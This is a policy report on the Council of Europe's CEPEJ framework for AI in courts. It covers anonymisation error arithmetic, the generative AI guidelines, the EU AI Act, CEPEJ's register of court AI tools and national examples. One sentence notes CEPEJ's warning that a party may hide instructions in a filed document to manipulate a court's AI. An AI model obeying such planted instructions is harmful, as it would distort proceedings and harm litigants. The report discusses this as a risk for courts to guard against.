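Suppose a court administration wants to publish 10,000 judgments a year, each naming five people whose identities it must protect. A supplier offers software that catches 99% of names. With this software, the court would still publish 500 of the 50,000 protected names each year.

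The court should first ask what the 99% measures. If it refers to people, the figure of 500 people exposed is correct. If it refers to each appearance of a name, many more could be exposed, because one missed appearance is enough to identify someone. If each name appears ten times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss per name is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the court would expose about 4,800 people.

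Privacy falls under the first principle, respect for fundamental rights. Non-discrimination matters too, because an average can hide unequal protection. If 5,000 of the names are foreign and the software misses 250 of them, along with 250 of the other 45,000, it still catches 99% overall, but a person with a foreign name is nine times as likely to be exposed. In the French pilot, the software removed foreign place names less reliably than French ones, which could disadvantage people living abroad. Staff corrected this by making the model rely more on the structure of the document.

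The quality and security principle requires the court to keep the unredacted judgments in a secure environment and preserve their meaning. Transparency requires an error report that staff can understand. Under the user control principle, staff must be able to correct the output before publication. Questions 8, 9, 10 and 12, on matters such as human alternatives and legal grounds, do not apply to name removal, but the other 25 do.

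Human checking reduces the damage, but if a reader needs six minutes per judgment, checking all 10,000 takes 1,000 hours and costs €30,000 at €30 an hour. Readers who find nine out of ten missed names will remove 450 of the 500 and leave 50. It is cheaper to have the software flag the 2,000 judgments with the lowest confidence scores and check only those. If they contain 400 of the missed names, the same readers will find 360 in 200 hours, for €6,000, but 140 names will remain across all the judgments. The French Court of Cassation uses this kind of alert to direct its annotators. It expects to receive three to five million decisions a year, and reading even three million at six minutes each would take 300,000 hours.

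The court should also check a random sample of judgments, because the marked ones can't show which names the software missed while reporting high confidence. If the supplier's figure is right, a sample of 500 judgments would contain about 25 missed names.

The court should refuse the software if the supplier cannot secure the original judgments, if nobody can explain or reduce a discriminatory error, or if the court can't afford the checking that its own error limit requires. It should set that limit before seeing the offers, because CEPEJ provides none. In cases involving children, sexual offences or protected witnesses, a single exposed name may be unacceptable, so a person should read every judgment before publication, even if the software's average error rate is low.

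Software that proposes an outcome to a judge needs a stricter check than software that removes names. A clerk can find a missed name by comparing two documents, but a judge can only test a proposed outcome by working through the case, which removes much of the time saved. The four questions that don't apply to name removal apply here, and if secret code or training data threatens a fair trial, that is a reason to reconsider using the software. A 99% agreement rate with past judgments would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because those judgments may be wrong or biased.

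### Guidance on generative AI

CEPEJ has issued two main texts on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to instructions.

GT-CYBERJUST prepared CEPEJ's information note of 12 February 2024, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) by judicial professionals*. Under the note, these professionals should confirm that the tool is authorised, enter only non-sensitive information that is already public, check that every reference exists and disclose their use of AI. They should not use the tool if they cannot judge whether its answer is correct. They also should not use it if they must know how it reached the answer, which rules out using it for much of the reasoning in a judgment.

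CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are more ambitious. The plenary adopted them on 4 and 5 December 2025. They tell courts to identify a problem first and choose generative AI only if conventional solutions are ineffective or inefficient. Introduction then proceeds in stages:

- Preparation: audits of the institution's readiness, training and oversight committees.
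- First phase: administrative support, such as extracting dates and amounts from documents.
- Second phase: routine drafting and preliminary checks on whether appeals meet formal requirements.
- Third phase: case-law research, summaries and, in highly standardised procedures, draft decisions for a judge to review.

The third phase requires good results from the earlier phases, and each step needs specific approval and a plan for reversing it. CEPEJ suggested pilots in payment orders, small claims and similar cases with only documentary evidence. Courts should not entrust AI with novel legal interpretation or constitutional review, or let it replace the judge's assessment of evidence. Cases involving minors, detention or fundamental rights require full human judicial intervention.

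The guidelines fill several gaps in the five principles. Judges should review AI output thoroughly, but they may opt out of receiving suggestions and need not justify rejecting them. Parties have a right to know which parts of a decision were made with AI assistance. The state should be responsible for harm caused by the system. CEPEJ also warned of a newer danger, that a party may hide instructions in a document to manipulate the court's AI.

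Two passages will be hard to apply. CEPEJ wrote that procedural law should predetermine the system's use, so that judges don't have to activate it, but also that its use must never be mandatory. A court can reconcile these by switching the system on by default and letting judges turn it off easily. The second passage permits only "interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes". Read literally, this would exclude the large language models that the guidelines are meant to help courts adopt. Courts will have to settle for traceable sources and outputs that a judge can verify.

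None of these texts creates a disciplinary offence. Under later Council of Europe standards, judges who use unauthorised AI tools, or misuse AI, should be open to disciplinary action, as Pușcaș (2026) reported on 30 November in *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*.

### What binding law adds

The EU's AI Act classifies any AI as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027. According to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), the EU postponed them from mid-2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus.

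Under the Act, suppliers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among others. Courts will have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before deploying it. A completed Assessment Tool can supply material for that assessment but cannot replace it. Parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices, which took effect in February 2025. One ban covers using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, a practice the Charter had already discouraged.

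The Act differs from what CEPEJ expected when it gave up its label. It includes legal penalties, but suppliers of AI used in the administration of justice carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without the independent check that CEPEJ once considered.

It also omits much of what the Charter covers. The recitals exclude purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk class. A law firm's tool for predicting a judge's decisions is also outside the judicial category, because it does not assist a judicial authority. Nineteen Council of Europe members are not in the EU.

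The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI can apply to those states. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, including by assessing risks and impacts. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it binds only parties that have ratified it. CEPEJ's June 2026 report uses the Convention's definition of AI but gives no ratification count. A court should check the Council of Europe's treaty list before treating the Convention as binding on its state.

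The Convention covers all sectors and contains no questionnaire for courts. The Council of Europe has a separate, general method for assessing AI's impact on human rights, called HUDERIA. The Advisory Board argued in CEPEJ's *Reflections* that each field needs to supplement the Convention, and that CEPEJ does this for justice.

### Whether courts still need an ethical framework

CEPEJ held a study session at its December 2024 plenary on whether AI in an increasingly regulated judicial environment still needs an ethical framework. The speakers included two senior figures from German and French courts, the secretary of the Council of Europe's AI committee and a UN human rights official. UIHJ's account lists the titles of their talks but not their arguments or any conclusion.

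The case against a separate framework is that it duplicates the law but is not legally binding. A court in the EU may soon have to complete a rights assessment under the AI Act, a data protection assessment and CEPEJ's form, with many of the same questions in each. Voluntary principles can also make a weak system look respectable, especially when its supplier fills in the form. If a safeguard is essential to a fair trial, a rule that litigants can enforce protects them better than a voluntary principle.

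The law on court AI is incomplete and slow to take effect. The AI Act's main duties for courts are still a year away, and they will not cover name removal, courts outside the EU or most tools sold to lawyers. General legislation also gives judges little guidance on how to treat a machine's draft. CEPEJ can revise its guidance at a plenary, while changing the Act takes new EU legislation. EU governments evidently saw no contradiction between the Act and the Charter, since in the year they adopted the Act, the Council of the EU (2024) asked for "special attention" to the Charter and CEPEJ's related guidelines.

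The stronger case is for keeping CEPEJ's framework and cutting the duplication. Where the AI Act requires an assessment, a court can use CEPEJ's questions for the section on judicial use and record each answer once. If no assessment is required, CEPEJ's form may be the only structured check, and its lack of error limits and outside review matters most.

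## How CEPEJ tracks the AI that courts use

CEPEJ keeps a public register, the Resource Centre, of the AI and other digital tools that courts use. The register opened in 2023 and contained 176 systems by June 2026. It is useful for finding out what other courts have tried, but it provides little evidence of how well the tools work, because states describe their own systems and CEPEJ doesn't test them.

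### How a system enters the register

Most entries in the register come from the European Cyberjustice Network, whose members are responsible for digitalising their national justice systems. Nearly all Council of Europe states take part. According to CEPEJ's *European Cyberjustice Network*, the network began on 16 November 2021, and its members also exchange experience and support local trials of new CEPEJ tools. CEPEJ announced in March 2023 that members had supplied information for the register's first version to Anca Radu, a researcher at the European University Institute. Anyone else can suggest a system through an online form.

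The AI Advisory Board then classifies the system and reviews it for publication. CEPEJ's *Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI* requires the information to be complete, relevant to the judiciary and verifiable. A public source or official reference must normally confirm that the system exists, but CEPEJ can in exceptional cases accept an authority's assurance about an internal system. Pilots qualify if they have "significant outreach".

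CEPEJ has described this review in two ways. Its *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the board reviews the data "to verify accuracy". On the register's page, CEPEJ says that it reviews only the choice of category and the decision to publish, and relies on the source for everything else. The second description is safer to rely on because it is more specific.

Each entry should include:

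- the system's name in English and the original language
- a short description, including the underlying technology
- its main field of use and any secondary field
- the country, the year of introduction and the coverage, from a single court to international
- the type of body that runs it and its main users
- its status (planned, pilot or functional)
- a link to an official source.

Readers can browse the register through a link on the Resource Centre page. Many systems belong to two fields of use, so it helps to look in more than one. For instance, CEPEJ gives OLGA, a German program that sorts claims over diesel emissions, as an example of decision support but also lists it under document search. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026) reproduces the English entries, as they stood on 19 February 2026, in one document that readers can search by keyword.

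### What a listing does not show

Inclusion in the register doesn't mean that CEPEJ endorses a system. The register has no fields for accuracy, cost or complaints, or for whether anyone has checked the system with the Assessment Tool. The label "functional" means only that the system is in operation. Some listed tools aren't AI, because CEPEJ also includes other technology it considers important for courts.

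An entry from Türkiye shows how much information can be missing. The copy published by the Greek Ministry of Justice describes a system that identifies "suspect information" about terrorist organisations during investigations and prosecutions. The system went live in December 2022 after tests found an accuracy of over 80%. The entry doesn't include what counted as a correct answer, or whether an error could link an innocent person to a terrorist organisation. CEPEJ's strongest reservations in its Charter are about profiling individuals in criminal cases, so a reader would need those details to judge whether the system is acceptable.

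A system's absence from the register proves little, because CEPEJ leaves out products for law firms, e-filing systems and ordinary case-law databases. It also warns that it may miss projects run by individual courts.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The Advisory Board has written two reports based on the register. The board finalised the first on 17 February 2025, when the register had 125 systems. The second covers 2025, when CEPEJ added 51 of the 176 systems, and the plenary adopted it in June 2026.

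| Field of use | Added in 2025 (51 systems) | Whole register at the end of 2024 (125 systems) | Greek copy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 33 | 41 | 70 |
| Information and assistance | 25 | 17 | 36 |
| Sorting, allocation and workflow | 14 | 38 | 43 |
| Removing or replacing names | 11 | 19 | 26 |
| Document search and review | 9 | 32 | 37 |
| Recording, transcription and translation | 5 | 13 | 17 |
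| Online dispute resolution | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Predicting outcomes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total classifications | 102 | 170 | 243 |

Decision support covers software that summarises files, extracts facts or calculates scales for sentences and compensation. In the first report, the board found that judges' systems still relied little on generative AI. In the second, CEPEJ attributed the growth of decision support to large language models, which staff use for research and drafting. The register now also includes general products such as Gemini and Copilot, which some authorities officially provide to judicial staff.

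CEPEJ counted systems when it added them to the register, and some were already several years old, so the 41% increase from 125 to 176 systems in a year doesn't measure growth in courts' use of AI. The 2025 additions include a 2023 Spanish tool that finds references to legislation and a 2021 Ukrainian database of Supreme Court positions.

Decision support made up 24% of classifications in the first report and 32% of those for systems added in 2025. The increase looks much larger when counted by system, from 33% to 65%, partly because the 2025 additions average two classifications each, compared with 1.36 for the earlier systems. The two reports together contain 272 classifications, 29 more than the Greek copy, so CEPEJ may have reclassified some systems.

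In both reports, the board wrote that most systems were operational and a significant number were still pilots, but neither text gives a percentage of pilots or a number of countries. The Greek copy allows a rough check for one field, document search. Of the 37 systems in that field, 17 are functional, 14 are pilots and six have no status. They come from 13 countries, four outside Europe. Other fields may have a different mix.

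The second report's most important finding on risk is that countries have no systematic way to collect and analyse data on the effects of these tools. The board wrote that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that nobody has yet shown it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. It also found that developers often pursue technology for its own sake instead of solving a defined problem, but gave no examples.

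The board warned about deepfake evidence, mistranslation, cyberattacks and "shadow AI", which is the unauthorised use of public AI tools by court staff. It suggested that courts adopt "zero trust" security, under which a network verifies every user and device before granting access to case files. These warnings are reasonable, but they come mainly from the experts' wider knowledge. The register doesn't record incidents, and the board acknowledged that it couldn't deduce this part of the report directly from the data.

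The first report dealt more with what counts as AI. The board found that national contacts tended to label almost all new IT as AI. It also considered internal court systems a possible problem for transparency and warned that prediction tools could pressure judges to conform to statistical patterns.

The board found no AI system in courts that works entirely without human supervision. As support, it wrote that the register had the fewest tools for automating judicial decisions, but the register has no such category. The smallest category was prediction, and the largest was decision support. The finding therefore rests on the fact that no one reported an autonomous system, which is weaker evidence when states choose what to report.

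### Gaps in the data and the proposed observatory

Reporting is voluntary, and some states describe their systems in much more detail than others. Germany, Spain and Türkiye account for 21 of the 37 document search systems in the Greek copy. Five of Spain's six entries are functions of a single document analysis suite, which another country might have listed once. CEPEJ acknowledged this problem and a related one in federal states, where similar tools can have different names. Some differences between countries are real, however. Molinari and Giacalone surveyed six EU states in *AI and digital justice in EU labor law* and found uneven digital maturity.

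Entries also go out of date. CEPEJ aims to update the register every quarter, but in February 2026 the entry for OLGA still gave the number of diesel cases pending in October 2022. A German system for detecting suicide attempts in prison, dated 2019, was still marked as a pilot. The pilot may still have been running, or nobody may have updated the entry. A court interested in a listed system should ask the authority that runs it for its current status and test results.

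At its June 2026 plenary, CEPEJ acknowledged how much work it takes to keep the register current. It proposes to address this with the planned observatory, which would combine the register with the network and the Advisory Board. Members hoped the observatory would meet states' need for information, particularly on risks. GT-CYBERJUST had discussed the first steps in March, according to CEPEJ's *First steps towards an Artificial Intelligence Observatory in the domain of justice* (2026).

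The plan's status is unclear. CEPEJ's 2026–2027 mandate for the working group is to "transform" the register into an observatory, but the plenary only encouraged the possibility of creating one. The plenary's report includes no budget or funder, though its mention of financial support suggests that CEPEJ expects to need contributions from states. The plenary met again on 3 and 4 December 2026, but no decision on the observatory was available as of 5 December.

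Combining the three bodies would not by itself improve the data. The observatory would have the same weaknesses as the register unless it had staff to follow up on old entries and states supplied test results and reported failures.

CEPEJ's regular evaluation of judicial systems could fill some of the gaps, because CEPEJ asks every state the same questions and checks the quality of the answers. The edition launched on 3 December 2026 uses data from 2025, and its drafts included a chapter on information technology. The ECHR notice of the launch includes no findings on AI. In 2027, CEPEJ plans to publish a fuller report on the impact of digitalisation and AI, based on states' answers to a technology questionnaire.

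### Spain, Croatia and Estonia

Three of the national presentations at the June 2026 plenary show why a count of "AI systems" can mislead. They covered software that follows fixed rules, AI that courts already use, and planned projects. CEPEJ's *Which part of judicial activity must remain irreducibly human?* (2026) distinguishes traditional automation, which follows rules people set in advance, from AI, which produces estimates that require closer monitoring.

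Spain's results come mostly from traditional automation. Olmedo Palacios (2026), in *Main successes and latest automation developments in Justice in Spain*, reported 23.3 million automated transactions by 1 June 2026. These included steps in nationality applications, payment orders and the cancellation of criminal records. The justice ministry put the savings at 1.8 million hours and €26.1 million, or less than five minutes per transaction and €14.50 per hour. The savings are plausible for clerical work, but the presentation doesn't explain how the ministry measured them, and they aren't evidence about AI that assists judges.

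Croatia uses AI to remove personal data from judgments. Its ANON system retrieves decisions from the courts' case management system 15 days after dispatch, according to the Croatian Ministry of Justice's *Anonymisation and publication of judgements*. It anonymises first-instance judgments automatically and publishes them on a public portal. Crnčec's *Automated Preparation of Decisions, Fully Digital Personal Bakruptcy Cases* reports 1.1 million published decisions but no error rate. If one in 1,000 of them revealed a protected name, that would be 1,100 decisions.

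Croatia's digital procedure for small personal bankruptcies relies on fixed criteria. The state's Financial Agency starts a case automatically when a person has owed less than about €2,600 for more than three years. The procedure goes ahead if the debtor consents or doesn't respond. The court then values the assets the debtor would have to sell. If they are worth less than about €1,300, it discharges the debt, and the case can end within a day. This can help people who can't pay, but because a case can proceed without a response, the notice must reach the debtor and be easy to understand.

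The country's planned "Predictive Justice" project is closer to the uses that worried the Charter's experts. It would estimate the length and cost of proceedings, analyse case law and help to draft decisions. Crnčec, who is also CEPEJ's vice-president, presented it as a way to make decisions more consistent and reduce subjective errors. Estimating how long a case will take is fairly harmless, but steering judges towards earlier outcomes risks letting a mass of past decisions replace the law, which CEPEJ warned against in 2018.

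Estonia never built the "robot judge" it became known for. The first CEPEJ report traces the story to a 2019 article in *Wired* and cites the Estonian justice ministry's 2022 denial. Lauri (2026) reports in *Towards fully digital courts with AI* that Estonian courts now use AI for translation, transcription and anonymisation. AI also checks submissions before they reach a judge, for example to find missing information in child support cases. The next step is for AI to draft procedural documents and initial judgments. Lauri stressed that human oversight remains essential, but a judge who starts from a finished draft will need time and a good reason to question it.

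### Whether the Charter has changed practice

The clearest sign of the Charter's influence comes from France. In *Automate to gain efficiency, equip the judge without dispossessing them*, Djemni-Wagner told the June plenary that the Charter "remains a reference". She said three French instruments share a core "inherited from CEPEJ": a judicial conduct charter with general provisions on AI, an AI charter at the Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court), and a forthcoming one at the Court of Cassation. The first two date from December 2025.

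Her account is useful but not independent, since she sits on CEPEJ's Bureau. The planned principles for the Court of Cassation also depart from the Charter on an important point. Judges could refuse to use AI and would have to verify its proposals, as CEPEJ recommends, but the principles include "no duty to disclose that AI was used". The Charter requires that litigants be told when AI has processed their case, which is one of its most specific protections. The final text may require disclosure in some cases.

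The evidence from other countries is weaker. Olmedo Palacios described Spain's digital strategy as aligned with CEPEJ's guidelines, but did not identify any changes Spain made because of them. Bulgaria's judicial ethics platform has a translation of the Charter, CEPEJ's *Европейска етична харта за използване на изкуствения интелект в съдебните системи* (2018), which makes it easier for judges to consult but doesn't show that they follow it.

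The Charter's influence is also difficult to separate from that of binding law. Croatia has non-binding guidelines for judges on generative AI, which Crnčec described as aligned with the EU's AI Act. The European Judicial Training Network (EJTN) reported that a speaker had presented a 2026 instruction from Spain's judicial council as part of a framework based on the Act and national law. Both documents may contain principles that also appear in the Charter, but that wouldn't prove that the principles came from it.

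Neither of CEPEJ's reports cites a judgment that applies the Charter or a study of whether courts comply with it. *Integration of AI into the Justice System of Ukraine* (Bernaziuk, 2026), a talk to GT-CYBERJUST, included rulings on the permissible use of AI. Such rulings would show an effect of the Charter only if judges had relied on it to reach their result, rather than citing it in passing.

The small 2024 pilot of the Assessment Tool came closest to a study of practice. A proper study would compare what courts planned before an assessment with what they bought, changed or rejected afterwards. CEPEJ could start collecting this evidence by adding two fields to the register, one for whether the authority had completed the Assessment Tool and one for what it changed as a result.
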